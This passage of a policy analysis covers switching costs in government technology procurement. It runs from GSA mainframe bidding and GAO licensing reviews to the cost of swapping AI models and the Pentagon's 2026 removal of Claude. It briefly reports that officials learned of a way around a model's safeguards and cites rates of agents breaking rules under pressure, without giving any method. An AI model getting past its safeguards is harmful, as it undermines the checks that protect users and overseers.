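| The office's present supplier | GSA counts the switching cost | GSA ignores the switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost supplier | Stays and pays 130 | Stays and pays 110 |
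| High-cost supplier | Stays and pays 120 | Switches and pays 110 + 20 = 130 |

When GSA ignores the switching cost, an office that already uses the low-cost supplier saves 20, because only the price it pays changes. An office that uses the high-cost supplier loses 10, because it has to switch and the lower price does not cover the cost of converting. The government as a whole gains if enough offices already use the low-cost supplier.

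The general condition follows from the average cost per office. Let m be the share of offices tied to the high-cost supplier, s the switching cost, and c_H and c_L the two suppliers' costs. If s is greater than the difference between those costs, the government pays on average:

- c_H + ms if it ignores the switching cost
- c_H + s − m(c_H − c_L) if it counts the switching cost

Ignoring it is cheaper when

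m < s / (s + c_H − c_L).

In the example, this means fewer than two-thirds of the offices are tied to the high-cost supplier. If the switching cost is smaller than the difference between the suppliers' costs, the threshold is one half.

A buyer can also count only part of the switching cost. Cabral and Greenstein give an example in which the suppliers' costs are 1 and 1.1, half the offices are tied to each supplier, and switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The government does best by counting 21.5% of the switching cost. By their formula, it then pays about 1.21 per office, compared with 1.35 if it ignores the switching cost and 1.55 if it counts all of it.

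The policy of ignoring switching costs when comparing bids works only if suppliers believe that the government will stick to it. Once the bids are in, an office tied to a high-cost supplier would rather stay, and it will complain that switching is unnecessary. If the government gives in, suppliers will learn to raise their bids again. Cabral and Greenstein argue that the General Services Administration (GSA) made the commitment believable because it chose the winner itself and administrative law fixed its procedures. They do not claim that the policy was right in the 1970s, since that depended on whether the dominant suppliers had lower costs than their challengers, a question nobody in the debate had asked. After 1979, GSA began to estimate switching costs systematically and add them to rivals' bids.

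The government can save money even when the country as a whole does not gain. In the example, an office that leaves the high-cost supplier spends 20 on conversion to reduce production costs by 10. The government recovers the difference by paying suppliers less elsewhere.

A customer could use the same approach to bargain over an AI developer's usage limits. If it committed to choosing the best offer at each renewal, however hard it was to switch, the developer would have to compete on terms as well as price. But Cabral and Greenstein's model treats switching as a known expense and leaves out any loss of service during the change. A developer might doubt that a military command would give up a working model for six months to honour a purchasing rule. The commitment is more believable for office software than for a system in use during an operation.

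### Restrictive software licences

In recent years the question has moved from mainframes to the cloud. GAO has twice reviewed what it calls "restrictive licensing practices", which are agreements or vendor processes that limit, impede or prevent an agency's use of software in cloud computing.

GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) covers the Army, the Air Force and the Navy, which had the Defense Department's largest cloud budget requests, and six of the department's technology investments. Officials from all three services and two of the six investments described restrictive practices by vendors. Some vendors charged extra when a customer ran their software on another company's cloud. One sold a widely used program only in a bundle with others, and another required a particular cloud provider. Officials thought the other four investments might have avoided such problems because their teams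 deployed software in the cloud from the start and had no older systems to move.

The second review, GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024), covered civilian agencies. Auditors started with 26 federal agencies and removed the Defense Department, GSA and the nine that spent less than $300 million a year on software and outside services. They sorted the remaining 15 into three groups by spending and picked two at random from each. The six were the Departments of Justice, Veterans Affairs and Transportation, the Social Security Administration, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management. Random selection protects against picking only agencies with a grievance, but six are too few to represent the whole government.

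All six agencies except the Office of Personnel Management reported restrictive practices. Three had to buy licences again to use software in the cloud, even though they already held licences for their own machines. Two paid extra to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud, and one paid a conversion fee. Three said that a vendor had required or encouraged them to use its own cloud. In one case, a contractor moved an agency's data into a vendor's cloud and, when the contract ended, made the agency pay to regain ownership of the data.

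None of the agencies could say how much the repurchased licences, extra charges or conversion fee had added to its costs. Officials told GAO that they had met few such practices and did not regard them as a significant problem. They may be right, but an agency that does not measure these costs has little basis for judging them. The Department of Veterans Affairs planned to spend about $985 million on software in 2025, yet Harris (2026), who directs GAO's work on information technology, told Congress in *Veterans Affairs* that the department was not tracking how many of its most widely used licences were in use.

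The remark most relevant to AI came from officials at some agencies, who told GAO that they were effectively locked in to large cloud providers even though no contract term required them to stay. They had configured their software to work with those providers, and changing it would cost too much. Deep integration can therefore tie a customer to a supplier that hasn't restricted it. For the same reason, GAO warned that the Office of Personnel Management might be locking itself in by moving its systems to a single provider, although the office had reported no restrictive practices.

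Some agencies protected themselves. All five that reported restrictions had cloud contracts with several providers. Two bought licences from other sellers to avoid the original vendors' terms, and one kept a system on its own machines because moving it would have required paying for the licences twice.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department write guidance on identifying restrictive practices and reducing their effects. The department agreed, and in January 2025 it said it planned to issue the guidance by the end of June 2026. GAO lists the recommendation as open. The 2024 review made two recommendations to each of the six agencies, one on guidance and one on putting someone in charge. Five agencies agreed. The Justice Department refused because GAO had taken its standards from industry practice, which does not bind federal agencies. GAO lists all 12 recommendations as open, though its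 notes on them stop at the replies it expected in May 2025. Veterans Affairs had still not carried out its two recommendations by March 2026. It had promised a working group that would deal with the problem by September 2026, but according to Harris it had given no update.

### Cheap entry offers

A supplier can also create dependence by charging very little at first. In 2021, after cyberattacks on federal agencies, Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical services. It also let agencies try its more expensive security products free for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. Renee Dudley reported for ProPublica in November 2024 that, according to former Microsoft employees, the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because switching to a competitor by then would be expensive and disruptive. Microsoft said its only aim was to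 respond to an urgent request from the administration for better security.

Both accounts may be true, since an offer can improve security and also tie the customer to the product. Greenstein's results suggest why free installation would be worth the expense to a supplier. Having a machine in the office at all predicted the next mainframe sale, and a free trial gets a product into the office without a competition over price.

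AI developers have made even cheaper offers through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates software deals for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to each federal agency for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then offered Gemini at 47 cents per agency through 2026, and in September xAI offered Grok at 42 cents for 18 months. The announcements included no renewal price, so an agency that built its work around one of these assistants had no promise of what it would pay later.

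The offers fit Farrell and Klemperer's model of early bargains, but simpler motives could also explain them, such as publicity or the hope that federal use will reassure private customers. Because several developers made similar offers within weeks of one another, an agency could try a number of models without depending on any of them. GSA itself suspended Claude at once in February 2026, despite the low price.

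### The government's own buying power

A study of the defence industry gives some reason to doubt that a supplier with few rivals can charge the government what it likes, though the evidence so far might suggest it can. Between 1990 and 2000, a series of mergers raised the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending from 21.7% to 31.3%. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2018) used these mergers to study what happens when the government has fewer suppliers to choose from.

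Carril and Duggan compared 97 categories of goods and services from 1985 to 2001 to separate the effect of mergers from other changes in defence spending. A merger reduces competition most where both firms already had a large share of the sales. When Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, for example, the two had 21.6% and 4.9% of the market for guided missiles, so the merger made a noticeable difference there. It made hardly any difference in the market for weapons, where Martin Marietta had 20.7% but Lockheed had almost nothing. As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that the government blocked in 1998, and did not find the same effects in the markets it would have changed.

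Competition did decline. By one estimate, a merger between two firms that each have 10% of a market would raise the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7.5 percentage points, from an average of about 42%. It would also raise the share of cost-plus contracts by 5.5 points, from about 15%. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee, so the government bears the risk that the work will cost more than planned.

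Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in total government spending in the markets where competition had declined most. They also followed 194 major weapons programmes and found that costs grew no faster at the merged firms than at other contractors. Their estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in yearly cost growth. However, these programmes were already under way when the firms merged, so the result is weaker evidence about the prices of new ones. Only 30 of the programmes at merging firms had data from both before and after the merger.

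Carril and Duggan infer that the government's power as a buyer held the suppliers back. The government is the main customer for many of these products and the only customer for some. It accounted for about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. A contractor that overcharges on one programme may also lose the next. Carril and Duggan did not observe this restraint directly. They acknowledge that the mergers may also have made the firms more efficient, and they call for more research.

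Carril and Duggan studied the loss of competing suppliers, not the cost of leaving an existing one. Their results are still relevant to a dispute over usage limits, because a supplier may gain leverage without raising its prices. Contract terms changed after the mergers, but costs did not noticeably rise. Carril and Duggan suggest that the merged firms may have used greater bargaining power to shift risk to the government.

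The government probably also has less buying power over an AI developer than over a maker of fighter aircraft or missiles. A missile manufacturer that loses the Pentagon has few other buyers, but an AI developer can still sell much the same model to businesses and the public, unless the government also uses its other powers to discourage them from buying.

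## What makes one AI model hard to replace with another?

Replacing an AI model takes more steps than replacing a mainframe did in the 1970s, but several of them are easier. The customer has to redirect its requests to the new model, adapt its prompts, retest the results and rebuild its agents. It may also have to repeat custom training, obtain a new security authorisation and retrain its staff. An office that uses the model only to answer questions can skip some of these steps.

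### Redirecting requests

Software normally reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a set format for sending a request over a network and receiving an answer. If the new model accepts the same format, a programmer may only have to change an address, a password and the model's name. Aggregators make switching even easier by selling access to many developers' models through one API. The leading aggregator, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models and lets customers name a fallback in case their usual model is unavailable (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

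This step usually takes little technical work. It can also require legal work if the customer's cloud provider does not sell the replacement, because the customer then needs a contract with another provider. In the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds offered Anthropic's models, while Microsoft's cloud offered OpenAI's. Microsoft has since added Anthropic's models.

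### Adapting prompts

Prompt wording that works well with one model may not help with another. Adapting it is mostly human work, because someone has to find out which wording suits the new model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Voronov and colleagues that the best prompt templates did not carry over even between models of the same family.

In newer experiments, moving prompts between models did less harm. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used software to tune prompts for one model on chess puzzles, then tried them on other models. Across 49 pairs of models, accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt tuned for a weaker model raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged system prompts, the standing instructions that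 a model receives before any request, among 11 models. Their accuracy at judging how one statement relates to another fell by 1.4% on average.

A small model can do much worse with a prompt tuned for another model. In *PMPO* (2025), a small DeepSeek model answered 77% of a set of navigation puzzles correctly with a prompt tuned for it, but only 58% with one tuned for a much larger Qwen model. *PMPO* concludes that prompts consistently work best on the model they were tuned for, but in its own results a Llama model scored 86% with the large Qwen model's prompt and 80% with its own. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and found that they usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases made their results worse.

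Instructions about format are the most likely to need changes when switching models. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* used software to translate prompts from one model to another and tested them on 128,000 labelled examples. Instructions about meaning carried over reliably, but rules about the structure of the output and formatting specific to one developer needed adapting. For example, an agency's prompt might ask for a name and a date in a fixed order so that a database can store them. If a new model adds a polite sentence in front, the database may fail to store the answer even if it is correct.

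Prompts cut to the minimum for one model may also fail on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as possible while keeping the prompts effective on each model. The short versions usually worked on other models, but one that worked on a Qwen model failed on all five others.

Unlike a mainframe program, a prompt will run on any supplier's model. But the answers may be a little worse, and a customer that does not test them may not notice.

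### Testing the results again

Two models with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, giving a model another model's system prompt changed about 10% of its answers but barely affected its accuracy. Replacing the model itself would probably change more. A customer that has spent a year learning which answers to trust therefore has to check again after switching models.

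This applies to safety as well as accuracy. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents followed their rules after coming under pressure. The rate was 97.1% with Google's Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM, a Chinese model. Switching from Gemma to GLM roughly doubles how often the agent breaks a rule, from 2.9% to 6.2%. That is an estimated difference of 3.3 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points.

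How well a model performs can also depend on the company that hosts it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, tested six open models, which any company may download and run, at competing hosts. One host's copy was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. Price did not reliably predict quality. A customer that moves to an open model to avoid depending on a single developer still has to test the specific service it buys.

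Testing a replacement model takes less human work when a computer can mark the answers. If the model writes software, a computer can check whether the program passes its tests. A summary of an intelligence report has no answer key, so an analyst has to read both the summary and the report. People then do most of the testing, and they have more to do when a mistake could cause more harm.

### Rebuilding agents

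An agent depends on its whole harness, not just its prompt. The harness is everything around the model: the instructions, tools, memory and rules that determine what happens next. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used software to improve harnesses for a small model that repaired faults in real programs. They then tested ten of these harnesses, unchanged, with two larger models on 108 repairs.

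On average, the improvements stopped helping. With DeepSeek V3.2, eight of the ten harnesses did worse than the plain one the experiment had started with. One harness did carry over well. It had raised the small model's success rate from 28.7% to 32.4%, and it raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's from 13.9% to 21.0%, mainly because its editing tool made up for a weakness that Qwen happened to have. Without the tool, Qwen made every change by typing commands and sometimes got the quotation marks wrong, so those repairs never reached the file.

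Three other experiments also kept the harness and changed the model: *AutoSaddler* (2026), *MemoHarness* (2026) and *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026).

| Experiment | Harness tuned for | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Solved 35.6% of tasks, against 30.0% with the default harness |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | All improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points |
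| *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* | A model from another developer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gave no answer on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks |

The failure in the last row happened because the harness showed the model all of its earlier notes at every step and set no limit on their length. The original model wrote short notes, but GPT-5.6 Luna wrote long ones, which eventually exceeded the amount of text the agent could handle. The designers had relied on how the original model happened to behave, perhaps without realising it, and a customer could easily do the same.

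The successes suggest that some improvements are good practice and will help almost any model, though *MemoHarness* cautions that larger tests are needed to confirm this. A transferred harness that helps may still be worse than one made for the new model. *ExpHarness* (2026) compared the two directly, and the transferred versions scored lower. A customer that moves its agents to a new model unchanged will probably lose some performance until it retunes them.

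The difficulty of fitting a new model into an existing harness is mainly technical, and it may be falling as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 54% of a set of programming tasks, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73% to 78%, though the survey compared fewer harnesses for these models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model performed well in eight configurations of six kinds of harness. This is DeepSeek's account of its own product, but developers do have a reason to build models that work in harnesses designed for their rivals' models.

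### Repeating custom training

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. The fine-tuning doesn't carry over to another model, so a customer that switches has to repeat it on the replacement. It can reuse the examples if it kept them and its contract allows this.

Fine-tuning can also tie a model to its harness, the software around the model. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned open models on software repairs in four harnesses. Each model did worse in at least one harness that its training had not covered, and the largest fall was from 49.7% to 20.4%. Two of the models at first failed completely in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because their training assumed a different limit on the length of text. The original models, before this fine-tuning, varied less between harnesses. A customer that fine-tunes may therefore find it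 harder to change both the harness and the model.

### Authorisation and staff

Better engineering does little to shorten the wait for a security authorisation, because the delay is legal and administrative. Scientific American reported that the Pentagon faced this wait in addition to the work of removing Claude from each connected system separately. A replacement already approved at the right level should avoid much of the wait.

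Replacing a model means retraining the people who use it, which is harder for some than for others. Scientific American expected the switch from Claude to be hardest for the Pentagon's power users, who had built the most customised workflows and knew Claude's faults best. They may also have benefited most from it, so an agency that asks only average users about the change could miss most of the loss.

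### How customers behave in practice

Customers on OpenRouter often change models, which suggests that not all of these steps are expensive. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there from January to April 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gained users quickly, and its growth levelled off within a few weeks. Popular programming tools such as Cline and Roo Code sent requests to models from several developers in the same week.

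Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces Fradkin's early analysis, found the same frequent switching over a longer period. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year.

Other parts of the same evidence suggest that customers switch less readily. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, it took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on rivals. It stayed popular even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per word of input and scored 73% on a programming test, compared with 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fradkin offers several explanations, including qualities that tests miss, brand loyalty and closer integration with programming tools. Only the last is a switching cost, so this evidence, like the loyalty rates of mainframe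 buyers, doesn't show whether customers stayed because switching was hard.

Using several models may not make a customer much less dependent on any one model or developer. An application may offer five models while each of its users sticks to one. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm's second model seldom came from a different developer.

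*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used more detailed OpenRouter records, which run to April 2026, to rank models and developers by customer spending. Only 35% of the top ten models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. Spending had also become more concentrated among developers since January 2024. Customers appear to change models readily, but often to a newer one from the same company. Only 36% of applications used two or more models in the latest month.

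Such averages mostly describe people who are trying things out. Among new accounts at five leading developers, between 6% and 13% were still active in the twelfth week. But *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still coming back in the fifth month. The study attributes this to lock-in, in which the first model to solve a customer's problem becomes part of the customer's systems, leaving little reason to rebuild them. That is plausible, but the users may also have stayed because the model still did the job best.

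### Letting AI do the conversion

AI agents can now rewrite large programs in days, and they can adapt prompts and harnesses too. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes software that produced prompts as good as an expert's with 97% less manual revision. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one harness lowered DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 28.1% to 24.7% when they first transferred it. After one round of automatic adaptation, the rate rose to 33.3%. But with eight of the ten harnesses, the success rate was still below 28.1% after two rounds.

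Automatic adaptation seems to depend on testing. Wang and colleagues let an AI system revise a harness and rewrite its own working methods as it went. When the system could not run its drafts, none of its versions beat the original on the tasks used to choose between them. When it could run a draft on a practice task before submitting it, it raised the success rate on new tasks from 34% to 41%. They ran each setup only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain makes sense, though, because an AI system that only reads about a failure may misjudge its cause.

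AI may therefore remove much of the technical cost of switching for a customer with good automatic tests, but a customer whose staff have to judge each answer will save less. AI doesn't reduce the legal costs, and it may not be available to help with the technical work on a classified network. If the network has only one approved model, the agency can get AI help with the conversion only from the model it is trying to remove.

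### Whether governments can switch as easily

Fradkin warns that OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters. OpenRouter's customers pay as they go and can try a new model without an official's permission. Programmers also have automated tests that make switching models safer. Most government offices have none of these advantages.

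The technical evidence should still apply to governments, because prompts work the same way there. The market evidence should also apply to governments' shallow uses of AI. A civil servant who asks a chat assistant to improve a letter is in much the same position as an OpenRouter customer, and the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared platform immediately. The evidence is least useful for classified work, where a replacement needs authorisation and a wrong answer may do serious harm. An integrator's platform might offer the military something like OpenRouter's common interface, but that would cover only the first step in replacing a model.

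### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested what happens when customers lose a model without notice. The export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic.

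Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The government then lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). TheCUBE Research's *Ecosystem Lock-Up* puts the interruption at 19 days.

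Customers lost Anthropic's two most advanced models, but its other Claude models stayed available. A customer could therefore switch to an older Claude model and probably keep its contract, its interface and most of its staff's habits. In terms of the earlier worked example, supply stopped at once but customers had a good fallback. The two models were also Anthropic's newest, so few customers had probably had time to build much around them. Even if this interruption did little damage, losing every model from a developer might do much more.

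It is unclear how many customers turned to an older Claude, how many went to a rival and how many waited. It is also unclear whether any agents broke down, as the one that moved to GPT-5.6 Luna did. Anthropic issued its statement on the day of the order, too early to describe what customers did next. TheCUBE Research treats the episode as proof that companies should prepare for such a loss, but it gives no example of a customer that suffered one, and its author sells the kind of system he recommends. OpenRouter records how much its customers use each model every day. If it carried Fable 5, its June figures could show whether the requests went to other Claude models or to Anthropic's competitors.

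## How long did it take the US government to stop using Claude?

Some US agencies stopped using Claude within hours of President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, while the Pentagon took until October. This was something like a natural experiment, because the order, not a researcher, imposed the same change on government offices that had integrated Claude to very different depths. The theory of leverage predicted that the more deeply an office had integrated the model, the longer it would take to stop using it.

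The timing fits that prediction, but Trump's order accounts for some of the difference between agencies. It required every agency to stop using Claude immediately, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War". The Pentagon might have moved faster with a shorter deadline.

### Civilian agencies

Trump posted the order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on a Friday. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pieced together the agencies' responses from their announcements and internal messages.

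| Date in 2026 | Agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced an end to all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
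| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude until further notice |
| Early March | Department of Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from several offices' systems |

Most of these agencies seem to have used Claude through a shared platform or ordinary accounts, which an administrator can switch off centrally. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, for example, ordered firewall blocks for all users.

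Agencies had more work to do where their contractors used Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

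These agencies were apparently willing to interrupt work before they had a substitute. A quick stop shows that an agency could do without Claude, but the agency may still have spent months looking for something as good. At least one contractor, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### The Pentagon's moving deadline

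When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's ban, he allowed at most six months, which would have ended on 27 August. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, formalised the ban in a memo, which the press dates to 6 March and the court to 5 March. The memo gave every part of the department 180 days, or until about 2 September. According to CBS News, it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

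The memo also let Davies grant exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" where critical work had no viable alternative to Claude, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon therefore accepted from the start that some use of Claude might continue past the deadline.

Davies then moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days. This memo is almost identical to the first but no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense does not explain the change, but a week earlier the California court had suspended the ban while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers in the ordinary way. Davies may well have rewritten the instruction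 to fit that ruling.

Removing Claude took between seven and just over eight months, counted from Trump's order to an exit in October. That exit came five to nine weeks after the deadline Hegseth set, but at most about a month after the last official deadline. 정 reported an overrun of about two months, which fits only the earlier deadlines.

### Why the Pentagon took longer

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although it was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, 132 days after Trump's order, and told them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. That left them 54 days, though some had heard about the order earlier.

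The contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a user may not know that a program relies on Anthropic, and Breaking Defense warned that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. The Pentagon had a similar problem, and on the eve of the ban it was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools (Defense One, *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026).

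Two people familiar with Palantir's Maven platform told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code (the report was carried by Air Force Times). One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude. A program written by Claude Code can run without Claude, so the rebuilding probably concerned prompts and steps that relied on Claude's answers.

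The Pentagon was also expanding Maven at the time. By September every combatant command, which directs US military operations, was using it, and the department was extending it to logistics, supply and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). By then Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Palantir was therefore changing the model in a system that more and more people needed, with fewer older systems to fall back on.

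Rival models were not ready to replace Claude either. A defence official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools had been the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google, OpenAI and xAI relied mainly on other clouds, and moving a model from one cloud to another would undo months of work. The military would also have to rearrange the data it fed into the models, check that a replacement worked as expected, and reconsider how it shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

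Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. This seems to conflict with Lauren Kahn's description of Claude on the classified networks as more like a chatbot than an agent. The agents may have run on other networks, or people may have been calling fairly simple automation "agents".

Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel and queried large datasets by hand while they waited for replacements for Claude, one official told Reuters. The Pentagon evidently had a fallback for at least some of the work. But Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said the change meant "a loss of productivity" and the expense of installing and certifying new systems.

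### Staff who expected a settlement

Some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. This added to the work that someone would later have to redo. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would reach an agreement before the six months ran out. Contractors were weighing whether to switch quickly to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

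Others thought Claude was better. One IT contractor said the department's career technical staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI", and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official who considered the change wasteful said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Another senior official said the loss of Claude Code had frustrated developers, but thought they should not rely on a single tool anyway. These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people, so they show that some staff resisted, but not how many.

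It was reasonable to expect a settlement. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon finalised its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Within days, Michael announced that the talks were over, Scientific American reported. But in late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some federal leaders wanted Anthropic's AI for combat and cyber defence, and that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed a deal had been "within inches".

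The government's signals remained mixed until the end. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. With leaders still disagreeing, officials may have thought it less risky to wait and perhaps have to rush at the end than to rebuild a workflow early and see the work wasted if the ban was lifted.

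### When did Claude leave Maven?

On 10 September, Michael told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. But in October, the BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in Maven the week before.

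Michael had given nearly the same figure earlier. Harici quoted him as saying that the department had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software and would finish by the end of September. Harici also reported that nearly all military systems, including Maven, had moved to other models. Either the last tenth of the software was very slow to remove, or Michael was speaking loosely both times.

The two accounts of Maven may be compatible, because work can move to another model without the old one being deleted. Palantir could have switched most users to ChatGPT or Grok by the summer and left Claude installed for a few workflows or as a backup. Maven also serves many commands, and one of them might have switched late or had an exemption. In any of these cases, Michael's "all" would be too strong, but his account would still be true for most users.

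Neither account is easy to check. Michael oversaw the change and wanted it to look successful, and the BBC's sources may have known about only one part of Maven. Most likely, the bulk of the work had moved by early September and some use of Claude continued until about the beginning of October.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People who knew the Pentagon's systems had forecast that the change would take anywhere from a few minutes to a year and a half. Their forecasts varied partly because they were forecasting different things.

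| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to swap the model | Scientific American, drawing on a source close to Palantir | Perhaps true of the swap alone; the full change in Maven took months |
| Three months or longer to regain a comparable model on classified networks | Sources of Defense One | About right as a minimum |
| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | Sources of Defense One | Too long for removing Claude; uncertain for matching it |
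| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders, in Air Force Times | Too long, on Michael's account |
| More frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer | A Pentagon official, in Defense One | ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August |
| Six months at most to remove Claude | Hegseth | Seven to eight months |
| Removal complete by the end of September | Michael, in Vincent | October |

The forecast that it would take minutes covered only the first step. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

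Three months was a better guess. DefenseScoop reported in May that eight companies had agreed to do classified work. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon evidently reached agreements with suppliers well before it had a working substitute.

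Certification went faster than Saunders expected. By Michael's account, people were using the replacements in Maven within about six months. Saunders probably had the department's usual procedures in mind, but the Pentagon had shortened them. According to Live in the Future, the Pentagon reported that new companies were joining its most sensitive networks in under three months, compared with 18 months or more before 2026. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models also had approval for secret work before the dispute began. It is less clear whether the Pentagon removed needless paperwork or useful checks. The difference matters to a customer that leaves one model for safety reasons, because a worse one may pass a hurried review.

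GenAI.mil shows that changes could be slow even without a classified network. Grok and ChatGPT joined the portal more than two months after the start of summer, and Vincent (2026) called their arrival "long-anticipated" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

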